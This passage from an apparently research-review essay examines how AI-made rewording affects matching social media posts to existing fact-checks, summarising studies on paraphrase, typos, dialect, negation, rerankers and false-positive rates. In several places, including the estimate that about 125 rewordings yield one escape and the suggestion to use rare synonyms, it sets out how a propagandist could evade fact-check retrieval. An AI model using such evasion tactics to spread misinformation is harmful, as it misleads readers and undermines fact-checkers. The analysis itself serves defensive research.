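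Another weakness of letter counting for fact-checking is that it ignores meaning. "Eases" differs from "cures" by three letters, so the sentence saying that lemon water eases the flu is only 3/45, or 0.07, away from A, and the software would label it copypasta. But letter counting is fast. It handled about half a million pairs in under three minutes on one processor core.

In the Venezuelan tweets, copied pairs outnumbered reworded ones nine to one. Those tweets predate ChatGPT, so people or simpler software must have done the rewording. Nearly half of the reworded tweets promoted the television series *The Walking Dead*. The data are useful evidence that the method works on real accounts, but they contain little political rewording and none by a current model.

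### Six kinds of edit

*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether machine rewording defeats claim matching. The researchers, two of whom work at Meedan, took tweets with a known fact-check, edited the tweets, and measured how far the right fact-check moved in the search results.

The researchers used two collections. CheckThat22 has 202 test tweets and 14,231 short fact-checked claims to search. FactCheckTweet has 537 test tweets and 59,951 full fact-check articles, which average about 680 words.

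The six kinds of edit were capital letters, typos and slang, negation, replaced names, dialect, and plain rewriting by a language model. All except dialect had a weak and a strong version. For example, the weak name edit replaced at most one name in a tweet, and the strong one replaced them all. The dialects were African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Jamaican Patois.

Ordinary software changed the capitals. GPT-4o made the other edits, first writing five candidates per tweet and then checking them under a separate prompt. It rejected any that the fact-check no longer covered, that made a different main claim, or that did not sound like a normal social media post. For plain rewriting, the weak version was the accepted candidate with the fewest changes from the original, and the strong version was the one with the most.

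The researchers searched for each tweet with BM25 and eleven embedding models, two of which they had trained further on the task. A reranker, bge-reranker-v2-gemma, then reordered the top 50 results. The researchers compared MAP@20 for the same tweets before and after editing. One point below means 0.01 in that score.

### What plain rewriting did

On CheckThat22, GPT-4o's rewriting changed first-stage scores by −1.7 to +5.3 points. Seven of the twelve search methods did better on the heavily rewritten tweets than on the originals. Only 185 tweets had an accepted rewrite, so each counts for about half a point, and changes of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

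Rewriting reduced accuracy more on FactCheckTweet, where ten of the twelve methods scored lower on heavily rewritten tweets. The small, widely used embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 lost the most, 9.2 points. One possible reason is that a full article often quotes the post it refutes, and rewriting removes the overlap with the quotation. Reranking cut the model's loss to 0.1 points, perhaps because the reranker processed whole articles, while the first stage compared tweets with one paragraph at a time. After reranking, no method lost more than about two points, and some gained more than three.

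The table shows the changes on FactCheckTweet, in points, for the strong version of each edit and for two of the dialects. NV-Embed-v2 is much larger, with about 7 billion parameters compared with 110 million, and led a standard ranking of embedding models at the time of the study.

| Edit | BM25 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 with reranking | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | −2.1 | −9.2 | −0.1 | −2.6 |
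| Typos and slang | −11.9 | −11.2 | −6.6 | −3.0 |
| Jamaican Patois | −10.2 | −8.6 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −11.1 | −8.6 | −4.5 | −3.4 |
| Double negation | +5.9 | −0.8 | +5.9 | −1.2 |
| Every name replaced | −19.2 | −3.7 | −10.5 | −13.0 |

Typos and dialect hurt the weaker methods more than fluent rewriting did. BM25 treats the misspelling "influensa" as a new word, and a small embedding model has had little training on that spelling but a lot on correctly spelled synonyms. Larger models are less affected, probably because their training text contains more slang and misspellings. But instructor-large, a small model with 335 million parameters, lost only 1.7 points to heavy typos on CheckThat22, while another small model lost 13.6.

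Some losses are easy to prevent. Putting a whole tweet in capitals lowered one model's score on CheckThat22 by 35.4 points because it treats "FLU" and "flu" as different words. Scores did not drop for models that ignore capitals, and converting every post to lower case before the search would solve the problem.

### Replaced names and negations

Replacing every name in the tweets lowered NV-Embed-v2's score on FactCheckTweet by 13 points, and the gap was still 11.7 points after reranking. For all-mpnet-base-v2, reranking widened the gap because it raised the score by about 15 points for the edited tweets and about 22 for the originals.

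On CheckThat22, the same edit lowered NV-Embed-v2's score by only 0.3 points. Magomere and colleagues suggest that swapped names matter more when the text to be matched is a long article. The samples are small because only 110 tweets in one collection and 164 in the other had an acceptable version with every name replaced.

It isn't clear that a system should match all these tweets. Some of the edits use another name for the same person or thing, such as "Qassem" for the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and the fact-check still applies. But the researchers also mention changing a Harvard study to an Oxford study, which could make a true statement false. So part of the 13 points may be a correct response to a different claim.

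Negation raises a similar problem. Magomere and colleagues count a denial as a match because the same fact-check helps to assess both the claim and its denial. This rule suits a journalist searching for earlier work, but not a platform that labels posts. A single negation lowered sentence-t5-large's score on CheckThat22 by 27.2 points. That model's training data included contradictory sentences as examples of non-matches, so its low score may be a strength for labelling posts.

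The reranker behaved similarly. A single negation lowered NV-Embed-v2's score by 0.5 points before reranking and by 7.6 points after. This counts as damage in the study, but a system that attaches verdicts automatically should rank denials lower.

Even the paper's example is ambiguous. It changes "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" to "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". Many readers would take the second sentence to mean that COVID-19 is less deadly than flu, which goes further than the original claim instead of denying it.

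### Why rewriting can make a claim easier to find

When GPT-4o rewrites a tweet, it tends to correct the spelling and spell out what the user left implicit. Much like claim normalization, this brings the text closer to a fact-checker's style. An operator who asks a model for a fluent version of a messy rumour may therefore make it easier to match to an existing fact-check.

Magomere and colleagues conclude that model rewriting improves performance overall, but it would be safer to say that this kind of rewriting did little harm. After reranking, ten of the twelve methods scored lower on the lightly rewritten CheckThat22 tweets than on the originals, each by less than two points. The gains were mostly either in the first stage for weaker embedding models or on FactCheckTweet.

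The BM25 results suggest why the effect was so mild. BM25, which only counts words, lost just 0.2 points on the most heavily rewritten CheckThat22 tweets. It relies on names and other rare words, so GPT-4o must have kept most of these while changing word order and common words. Near-duplicate detection could still fail on such texts because it depends on unbroken sequences of words, but an ordinary keyword search would find them.

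The paper's measure of word overlap, which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words, also suggests that C is somewhat more heavily reworded than the strong rewrites on CheckThat22. The overlap is 0.32 between A and C, compared with 0.41 for the strong rewrites. Someone trying to avoid a match could reword a claim even more heavily than C.

### What a hostile rewriter could do differently

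Magomere and colleagues gave GPT-4o both the tweet and the fact-check and told it to keep the fact-check applicable, so its rewrites may have borrowed the fact-checker's words. A propagandist could instead give a model the fact-check and tell it to avoid those words. The study did not test this because it was about natural edits by ordinary users.

The filtering may also have removed difficult cases. On FactCheckTweet, 166 of the 537 tweets had no accepted version for the strong rewriting test. In a human check of 60 edited claims, every claim GPT-4o had accepted was valid, but it had rejected about 44% of the valid ones. If it tended to reject rewrites that looked unlike the original, the remaining rewrites would be easier to match than machine-reworded claims in general.

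Three of the study's own authors did that human check, which covered typos, names and dialect but not the plain rewrites, so the evidence that the plain rewrites kept their meaning comes only from GPT-4o. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often such rewrites change a claim's meaning. The researchers told a model to polish scientific claims or insert single words without changing the meaning, and four researchers judged 282 of the results. They found 81.8% consistent with the original, but only 74.5% when the prompt had asked for a version that would impress reviewers. The judges often disagreed about which claims had changed. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of model rewrites, argues that a check on meaning must catch changes in a claim's strength however the surrounding text is phrased.

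It is possible to estimate how many rewordings an operator would have to generate to find one that escapes. In Richard and colleagues' test, about 0.8% of the altered messages fell outside the threshold for the same meaning. If rewordings escape at that rate, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* rewordings escapes is

*1 − 0.992^n*.

With 100 rewordings, the chance that at least one gets through is about 55%, and on average the operator would need 125 attempts for each success. Generating 125 short sentences costs almost nothing. The average score over all rewordings, which both studies report, is therefore a poor guide to how often an operator who selects the worst-matching ones would succeed. Magomere and colleagues selected from their candidates the rewrite that differed most from the original in its letters and words, not the one that matched the fact-check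 worst.

The estimate of 125 attempts assumes that the operator can test versions on the platform's system or a close copy, and that every version keeps the original meaning. It also covers only matching by embeddings with a fixed threshold. A reranker or a language model that judges the claim and fact-check together may catch some versions that the embeddings miss, but only if the retriever puts the right fact-check on the short list.

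*SUCEA* (2025) describes a system for the related task of finding evidence about claims that people deliberately worded to have little overlap with that evidence, so that a search would fail. The system splits a claim into parts and runs a first search, which is not expected to find the right result. It then rewords each part using names, numbers and places from what it found, and searches again. A matching system could do the same with C. A first search for influenza and lemon water might return several fact-checks about flu remedies, and their vocabulary could improve the second search. But the system might edit the claim until it fits a fact-check that does not apply.

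### Training and normalization as repairs

Magomere and colleagues tried three ways to make all-mpnet-base-v2 less sensitive to edits. One was fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, using 1,195 tweets and their fact-checks. They made the training harder by adding non-matching fact-checks that shared many words with the tweet.

Another was distillation, in which a copy of the model learns to give an edited claim the embedding that the original model gave the unedited one. Write *M* for the original model, *M′* for the copy, *s* for a claim and *t* for its edited version. Training reduces the average of

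*(M(s) − M′(s))² + (M(s) − M′(t))²*.

The first term keeps the copy from changing its embedding of the original claim, and the second pulls its embedding of the edited claim towards the original's. If *M* gives A the pair (3, 4) and the copy gives a misspelt A the pair (4, 3), the second term is 1 + 1 = 2, and training pushes it towards 0. The training needs no labelled matches, because GPT-4o can produce the edited claims. The researchers made 11,593 pairs and expanded them to about 71,000 by pairing different edits of the same claim.

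The third repair used claim normalization, the task that *From Chaos to Clarity* (2023) introduced. GPT-4o did the rewriting, so the embedding model did not need to change.

The table gives MAP@20 for the first stage of the search. The 721 tipline messages are real and come from a collection supplied by Meedan, with 1,261 fact-checks to search. The messages average 150 words, cover topics absent from the training data, and contain no added edits.

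| Model | Names replaced (CheckThat22) | Nigerian Pidgin (CheckThat22) | Tipline messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| with distillation | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| with claim normalization | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| with fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| with fine-tuning and normalization | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| NV-Embed-v2, unchanged | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

On CheckThat22, fine-tuning and normalization together recovered about 20 points. On the tipline messages, they gained about 10 points, which brought the small model close to the performance of a model more than sixty times its size. Distillation gained up to 15 points on edits like those in its training data but only about one point on the tipline messages, so the model seems to have learned to handle particular edits more than rewording in general.

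NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.97 on CheckThat22 tweets even with every name replaced, but only 0.64 on the tipline messages. The tipline collection should have been easier to search because it has far fewer fact-checks. The gap between the two scores is far larger than the effect of any edit on that model. Length, new topics and a different kind of writing appear to make matching much harder than a fluent paraphrase does. A newsroom that tested its system only on reworded versions of familiar tweets would overestimate how well it works.

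Normalization requires a call to a language model for every incoming message, and GPT-4o refused to process two claims about politics or religion. The researchers tested the repairs only on typos, negation, names and dialect, so they did not measure how much normalization helps with plain machine rewriting. In the SemEval competition, rewriting posts before the search helped one team and hurt another.

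The benefit of normalization also depends on the search method. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) measured the effect of normalization in a system that checks whether a cited source supports a statement. It improved retrieval for both BM25 with a reranker and a language-model search, but it helped the language-model search more. A plausible reason is that a word-based search like BM25 benefits when normalization restores a standard term, but cannot use a clearer statement of who did what.

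### Rerankers and shared words

Reranking recovered most of the performance lost to rewriting in Magomere and colleagues' test, but it may work less well when a wrong candidate shares many words with the post. In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested six rerankers, including the one Magomere and colleagues used. Their most relevant dataset, DRUID, pairs fact-checked claims with passages from the web, and the reranker has to put a relevant passage first.

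BM25 chose a correct passage for 66% of the DRUID claims, and the two best rerankers did so for 73%. The gap was much larger on ordinary search questions answered from Wikipedia, where BM25 scored 46% and GPT-4o scored 85%. Every reranker's first choice on DRUID agreed more often with BM25's scores than with the correct answers.

To find out why, Hagström and colleagues compared the best-matching correct passage with the best-matching wrong one:

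*D = (highest similarity of a correct passage) − (highest similarity of a wrong passage)*.

They calculated similarity with BM25. When *D* is well below zero, a wrong passage shares more of the claim's important words than any correct passage does. The rerankers made most of their mistakes on these cases.

For example, the fact-check of A shares four words with C. Suppose the archive also holds a fact-check of the claim "Two days of warm weather is enough to kill influenza", which shares eight words with C. If similarity is the number of shared words, *D* is 4 − 8 = −4, and a reranker that relied on shared words would put the warm-weather fact-check first. Rewording can therefore harm matching even when the right fact-check reaches the short list, because it can give the post the vocabulary of a different fact-check.

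The problem shrank when the researchers adapted the prompt to fact-checking. GPT-4o's score on DRUID rose from 73% to 83%, and that of the reranker from Magomere and colleagues' study rose from 73% to 77%. The passages in DRUID are evidence for or against a claim, not fact-checks of the same claim, so these percentages do not carry over directly to matching. GPT-4o is also much less capable than the models available at the end of 2026.

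### Reworded news captions

A larger experiment with varied AI-made news at first seems to give a much worse result. In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built DriftBench, a set of 16,000 news items, each with a picture and a caption. They used GPT-4o to reword or falsify captions and an image generator to vary or invent pictures. Six systems then judged whether each item was real or misleading, using evidence from the web. Their F1 scores fell by an average of 14.8%.

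Changed pictures caused most of that fall. With a reworded caption and the original picture, the share of real items that GPT-4o-mini recognised as real fell from 75.6% to 74.7%. With the original caption and a regenerated picture, it fell to 35.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop from rewording, 5.5 points, but it dropped 35.7 points when the picture was changed. Two of the systems built specially for this task did very slightly better with reworded captions.

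The rewording was light. In one example, volunteers who "fight to contain" a bushfire at Winmalee in Australia's Blue Mountains became volunteers who "work to control" it, while the names and the day stayed the same. Human judges found that 98.6% of the altered real items they examined kept their core meaning. Such changes leave many distinctive words for a search engine to match.

DriftBench tests verification, so it cannot measure how often a reworded claim fails to match its fact-check. Its results still matter for matching because many systems use the text or the picture to search for web evidence. In a test with changed pictures, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the retrieved evidence became less relevant. If a platform finds old fact-checks partly by recognising the picture, generating a new picture may do more to prevent a match than rewriting the caption.

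Wu and colleagues found a similar result for text with newer models. They had 11 open-weight models, including two from Google's Gemma 4 family, judge scientific claims against a table or figure. Rewriting the claim did not significantly reduce accuracy for most of the models. However, a more cautious tone made nearly all of them more likely to accept a claim, whether or not the evidence supported it.

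### Newer search models

Two studies from 2026 tested newer embedding models on reworded queries, though neither used fact-checks. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* compared embedding models built from large language models with older, smaller designs. The newer models' advantage was clearest on misspelt queries, as Magomere and colleagues' results would suggest, and much narrower on some other kinds of variation.

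*Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) tested four embedding models on difficult questions that require reasoning. The models differed in robustness mainly on questions with swapped synonyms or deliberately inserted words, and less on questions that were paraphrased as a whole. This is compatible with the small losses from GPT-4o's rewriting, because a model asked to rephrase a claim usually keeps its central terms, which help the search. An operator who wanted to hide the lemon-water claim would do better to replace "flu", "lemon" and "cures" with rare synonyms than to ask for a paraphrase, although readers might then find the claim harder to understand.

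## When a rewording becomes a different claim

An operator who uses rare synonyms to keep the lemon-water claim from being matched may also keep readers from understanding it. This could limit evasion, because a text that moves away from the checked claim does less to spread it. Magomere and colleagues give a similar reason for studying natural edits instead of attacks: misinformation has to convince people as well as fool a model.

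### The trade-off argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. To escape, a text must score low against the fact-check, so that it falls below the threshold or off the short list.
2. The score falls only when the meaning moves away from the checked claim.
3. A text that has moved that far makes a different claim, which the old fact-check does not answer.
4. The operator gains only if readers come to believe the checked claim itself.

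If all four are true, any text that escapes is useless to the operator. Let *E* be the set of texts that escape the matching system, *S* the texts that the old fact-check still answers, and *M* the texts that still mislead readers as the operator wants. The argument is then

*E ∩ S = ∅* and *M ⊆ S*, therefore *E ∩ M = ∅*.

The operator is looking for texts in both *E* and *M*. If such a text is also in *S*, the software has missed a true match that better software could find. If it is outside *S*, the software was right not to match it, and fact-checkers have to write something new.

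### Whether scores follow meaning

When Magomere and colleagues added capitals, typos or dialect without changing the meaning, scores fell sharply for some of the smaller embedding models. A lower score from these models therefore does not always mean that the claim has changed. Such edits had less effect on the scores of the much larger NV-Embed-v2.

A rewording can also change the meaning a lot while barely changing the similarity score, as happened with some models when a tweet gained a "not" or lost a name. Models can also fail to distinguish numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the figure, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Embedding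 Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) may explain this, since it found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how they looked as text than on their values.

Changing "two days" to "twelve days" in A would therefore probably leave its similarity score almost unchanged. But most people get over the flu within two weeks anyway, so the new claim would seem to come true for most people who tried the drink, and a fact-check would have to explain why that doesn't show that the drink works. The system would still declare a match, so the change wouldn't help an operator escape detection. But it means that a high similarity score can't establish that a reworded version makes the same claim.

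Low word overlap is no better a guide to whether a rewording makes the same claim. In an example from *SUCEA*, critics faulted the novel *Sister Carrie* for "never mentioning the name of God", according to the evidence. In a deliberately evasive "paraphrase", they faulted it for "taking the Lord's title in vain". The two quoted phrases share only the word "the", but they describe nearly opposite offences.

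### Five versions of the lemon-water claim

Suppose the old fact-check refutes A by explaining that nothing in hot lemon water acts on the influenza virus. The table compares A with five versions of it, from a synonym swap to an insinuation.

| Version | How many of A's ten words it contains | Does the old fact-check answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap: "Sipping hot lemon water heals influenza within 48 hours" | 4 | Yes |
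| Vaguer: "A hot citrus drink clears up winter bugs in no time" | 1 | On one reading |
| Weaker: "Hot lemon water may help you get over the flu sooner" | 5 | Not by its verdict |
| Anecdote: "I drank hot lemon water and two days later my flu was gone" | 6 | Only what it implies |
| Insinuation: "Funny how the people who sell flu medicine never mention lemons" | 2 | No |

The synonym swap has the same truth conditions as A, so a system that misses it has made a mistake.

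The vaguer version can be read in two ways. If it means that any hot citrus drink clears up any winter illness, it includes A, so refuting A refutes it too. If it means only that some hot citrus drink helps with some winter illness, it can be true even if A is false. On either reading, the claim about speed can't be tested, because "in no time" sets no specific deadline.

The weaker version could be true even though A is false, because a drink might shorten an illness by a few hours without curing it. The old article may discuss this, but someone would have to read it to find out.

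The anecdote may be an honest report, since some people recover quickly and others mistake a cold for the flu. The fact-check addresses the suggestion that lemon water caused the recovery. Linking to the fact-check would help readers, but a "false" label would imply that the writer lied about their own illness.

The insinuation's literal claim is about what drug sellers mention, not whether lemon works. A writer who received the fact-check could reply that they never said lemon cures anything.

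The anecdote and the insinuation are also the hardest cases for the premise that an operator gains only if readers believe the checked claim. An operator who wants people to distrust doctors doesn't need them to believe in the two-day deadline, or even the cure. This follows from Simon and colleagues' point that the broad narrative matters more than the particular content. But some false claims do harm only through a detail. A message giving a false polling date won't keep anyone from voting if it is reworded to say only that the election is "later than you think". The trade-off is therefore strongest for such claims and weak for propaganda meant to create a mood.

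### What vagueness does to a search

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much vague wording interferes with a search for evidence. They had a small language model rewrite claims using persuasion techniques such as slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness. They kept the 15 techniques that rarely changed whether a claim was true, then searched Wikipedia for the pages needed to check each claim.

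Making claims vaguer hurt retrieval the most, lowering the share of the right evidence found in the top five results by 0.54 for BM25 and by 0.44 for Contriever, an embedding model. For example, "50 days" became "approximately one and a half months" and "Thanksgiving" became "holiday season". Repeating parts of the claim lowered the share by only 0.06 for BM25 and 0.02 for Contriever.

Plain paraphrasing reduced accuracy only slightly in the study's verdict test. When a classifier received the right evidence, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.3% to 91.2% for paraphrased claims, and to an average of 76.4% for the persuasive versions. Most of the drop came from edits that changed what the claim said or emphasized, as we would expect from the trade-off argument.

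Leite and colleagues required only that a rewrite keep a false claim false and a true claim true, and they checked this on a sample of 690 rewrites. This is a looser standard than requiring the same truth conditions. Making a claim vaguer can make it true. For example, if something lasted 46 days, "50 days" is wrong but "approximately one and a half months" is right. The researchers removed most of the techniques that caused such reversals, but a false claim can also become a different false claim. It would be correct for a fact-check retriever not to match some of these vague versions. People may disagree about which ones, since Leite and colleagues cite earlier research in which human fact-checkers often disagreed about vague claims.

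The study also shows how much an attacker gains by choosing among versions. With the right evidence supplied, an average rewrite of a false claim got the classifier to call it true 7% of the time. When the attacker could pick the most damaging of the 15 versions, that rose to 75.9%. If each version had an independent 7% chance, at least one would succeed with probability

*1 − 0.93¹⁵ ≈ 0.66*,

so selection alone accounts for most of the increase. On a second dataset the average was 3.9%, which gives 45% by the same formula, and the measured figure was 43.4%. Selection was just as effective against the search. In the worst case, both search methods found at most 9% of the right evidence in their top five results.

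### AtomEval's recount of successful attacks

Studies of attacks on fact-checking systems commonly count a rewrite as a success if it changes the system's verdict and still resembles the original claim. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that many such rewrites succeed because they have changed the claim. One example is the false claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, when it dates from 2007. Mistral-7B, a small open model, changed the date to 2007, which removed the error it was supposed to disguise. GPT-4.1 kept 2010 and attributed it to "insider reports", so its version still made the false claim.

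AtomEval breaks a claim into atoms, each with a subject, a relation, an object and an optional modifier. A has a single atom:

*(drinking hot lemon water, cures, the flu, within two days)*.

If three parts of an atom in the rewrite match the original and the remaining part does not, AtomEval rejects the rewrite. It should therefore reject "eases the flu", although it compares the parts by similarity and so still has to tell "eases" from "cures". A rewrite that passes gets a score:

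*validity = max(0, 1 − (0.3 × core + 0.3 × conflict + 0.3 × drift + 0.1 × leak))*.

*Core* is the share of the original claim's atoms missing from the rewrite. *Conflict* is the number of contradictory pairs of atoms in the rewrite divided by its total number of atoms. *Drift* is the share of the rewrite's atoms found in neither the original claim nor the evidence, and *leak* is the share found only in the evidence. If a rewrite keeps A and adds that Harvard doctors have confirmed it, one of its two atoms is unsupported, so *drift* is 0.5 and the validity is 0.85. This validity is reasonable because the fact-check of A still applies to the first half of the rewrite.

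Human judges also found that rewrites often changed the claim. Of 420 adversarial rewrites of 100 claims, they judged 217, just over half, to be invalid.

The main experiment used a verifier based on Llama 3 and 400 false claims from FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. The table shows results averaged over five kinds of attack.

| Model that rewrote the claims | Rewrites that fooled the verifier | Rewrites that fooled it and kept the claim |
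|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 20.6% |

Removing the rewordings that changed the original claim cut Mistral-7B's success rate by about two-fifths and put it behind Qwen. GPT-4, the strongest model, was the least effective with or without them. It may have stayed closer to the original claims or tended to avoid misleading text. Cen and colleagues conclude that stronger models do not necessarily write more effective adversarial claims.

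A later version of their paper, which revised the test of whether a rewrite preserves the claim, reports very different figures. GPT-4.1 had 51.66% valid successes and Mistral-7B had 15.11%, so the earlier ranking does not always hold. Of the rewrites that left information out, 78.40% fooled the verifier, but only 0.27% did so while preserving the claim. The researchers also repaired 40 rewrites so that they made the original claim again, and only nine still fooled the verifier. This is the most direct support for the trade-off, because it suggests that most of those rewrites had worked by changing the claim.

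The result for omissions depends heavily on what counts as the same claim. In the first version of the paper, Qwen's success rate with omissions fell only from 55.5% to 52.0% after the recount. If a rewrite drops "within two days" from A, the old fact-check still applies unless it refutes only the deadline. Neither version of AtomEval tests whether a particular fact-check would still apply.

AtomEval also does not test the search for existing fact-checks. The verifier received the same fixed evidence for the original claim and the rewrite, so no retriever had to find evidence using the reworded claim.

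### Drift over repeated rewriting

Language models also change claims when nobody wants them to. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases sounded either more or less certain than the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to add certainty as to remove it. When a Claude 4.5 model repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% had become more certain after one round and 40% after five. A language model judged how certain the sentences sounded, and the human annotators who tested its reliability agreed only weakly with one another.

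Claim A has no "may" to drop, so rewording that removes hedges probably affects it less than it affects a cautious rumour. Removing the hedge from a cautious rumour makes it easier to refute, which is the opposite of what someone trying to evade matching needs.

A text's meaning changes more when models reword it many times. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Both the wording and the meaning quickly drifted from the originals, and they drifted faster when different models took turns.

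In *MPCG*, Chong, Tang and Tung (2025) simulated how people with different politics might retell a claim. They took 678 claims from PolitiFact and had a Llama model without the usual safety refusals restate each one as a Democrat, a moderate and a Republican. Three rounds, in which the model also saw earlier versions, produced 10,170 claims.

The average cosine similarity to the original claim was 0.644 after one round of rewording, 0.625 after two and 0.618 after three. About 93% of the total drop from 1 came in the first round. Claims from successive rounds had a similarity of about 0.70 to each other, so the model kept changing them without moving them much further from the originals, probably because it was given the original claim in every round.

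Systems that judge whether claims are true did much worse on the retold versions. DeBERTa V3 Large, the best system on the original claims, had an average F1 of 71.7% across the verdicts true, half true and false. That fell to 36.1% after the first round of retelling, close to guessing, and then hardly changed. However, a small language model had assigned the "correct" verdicts, and the systems had to judge the new claims using the evidence PolitiFact had gathered for the old ones. If a persona changes the emphasis or adds an accusation, that evidence may not be enough to settle the new claim. In a sample of 300 retold claims, an automatic tool rated 77% as possible to check, most of them only with a further web search. The study doesn't test whether a search would still find the original PolitiFact article.

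### The missing experiment

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 published attacks, of which 38 change the claim, 13 change the evidence and two create new pairs of claim and evidence. The attacks on claims range from misspellings to sentences that mix facts from several sources. One of them, which rewrote claims in conversational language, cut the recall of a Wikipedia search tool from 90% to 72.2%. Existing defences address only 13 of the 53 attacks. Liu and colleagues write that an effective attack must remain fluent and keep the claim's original label, but researchers have no common benchmark for comparing attacks and have seldom tested whether people notice them. The survey divides automated fact-checking into finding claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification, with no step for finding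 an existing fact-check.

No published study appears to have optimised rewordings to evade a fact-check retriever. This is the main gap in the evidence. Magomere and colleagues call the robustness of claim matching underexplored. Several studies come close, including *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), which attacks systems that check claims by searching the web. The table shows what three of the others leave out.

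| Study | What the system searches | Picks the most damaging rewrites? | Test of whether the claim survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magomere and colleagues | Fact-checks | No | GPT-4o judged whether the fact-check still applied |
| Leite and colleagues | Wikipedia | Yes | The claim stayed true or stayed false |
| Cen and colleagues | Nothing, the evidence is fixed | No | Comparison of atoms |

The missing experiment would combine a real archive of fact-checks, rewrites chosen because they match badly, and people who judge whether the old fact-check still answers each rewrite. Other readers would have to report what the rewrites led them to believe, which none of these three studies measured. The results would have to separate missed matches from rewrites that make a new claim, because a better retriever can fix only the missed matches.

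## False matches and where to set the threshold

Ranking fact-checks is easier than declaring a match, because it doesn't require deciding whether any of them applies. Abootorabi and colleagues told GPT-4o to rank the ten most relevant fact-checks for a post and gave it no way to answer that none applied. If someone posts a recipe for lemon tea, a system like this still returns ten fact-checks, perhaps with the fact-check of A at the top. A platform that labels posts automatically needs a rule for when to apply no label.

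Systems usually match a post to a debunked claim when their similarity score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more rewordings of the claim, but also more denials ("No, hot lemon water does not cure the flu"), jokes about miracle drinks, news reports about the rumour, and true statements about what people drink when they are ill. Most posts don't repeat any checked claim, so even a very low error rate can produce more wrong matches than right ones.

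### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a platform receives one million posts a day, and 1,000 of them repeat a checked claim. A matching system finds 90% of the repeats and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other posts (its false-positive rate). It would make 900 correct matches and about 5,000 wrong ones, so only about 15% of its matches would be correct (its precision).

In general, if *π* is the share of posts that repeat a checked claim, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate,

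*precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)*.

The table holds recall at 90% and varies only the false-positive rate. The last column gives the precision the same system would have in a test where half the posts matched.

| False-positive rate | Right matches a day | Wrong matches a day | Precision on the platform | Precision in a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 99.9% |
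| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% | 99.99% |

The three systems look equally good in the balanced test, but on the platform one is usually right and another is usually wrong. Tests in which every post has a matching fact-check, such as the SemEval ranking, do not measure false positives of this kind.

The same arithmetic applies to lowering a threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold of the best system in the table raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 0.05%. The system then finds 50 more repeats and makes about 400 more false matches. Overall precision is 66%, but only one in nine of the additional matches is right.

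### Denials and other posts on the same subject

Most false matches are posts on the same subject as a checked claim, and many of those posts are corrections. In *Angry but Accurate*, Choi and Ferrara (2026) used BM25 to retrieve 100 tweets for each of 15,374 false claims about COVID-19. A classifier then labelled each tweet as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. After removing neutral tweets, duplicates and ambiguous cases, they had 195,922 tweets that supported a false claim and 68,815 that opposed one, or about a quarter of those left. That share is approximate because the classifier was right about 83% of the time in testing.

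Tone is little help in telling tweets that deny a claim from tweets that repeat it. The denials were slightly angrier and sadder on average. When Choi and Ferrara trained other classifiers on 23 features of the accounts and the writing, but not on the content of the tweets, the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* reports a similar result for cancer. The 2026 study searched Twitter for posts about fact-checked cancer claims, and its classifier categorized 68% of the posts as supportive, 22% as irrelevant and 10% as something else. If the classifier was right, a platform that labelled every post the search found would have mislabelled almost a third of them.

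Checking how the post and the claim are related, instead of how similar they are, can help avoid such mistakes. In *Automated Claim Matching with Large Language Models* (2023), annotators labelled pairs of claims and tweets as entailment, contradiction or neutral, which separates repeats from denials. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a multi-document summarisation system that groups similar claims by their embeddings. Because embeddings place "30 killed" close to "47 killed", the system merges two claims only if a second model finds that each implies the other. Without that check, the precision of the merged pairs fell from 90% to 71%.

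A two-way check like this should reject "eases the flu" as a match for A, but it would also reject a post that adds a detail to a refuted claim, even though the fact-check still applies to that post.

### Language models as judges in 20 languages

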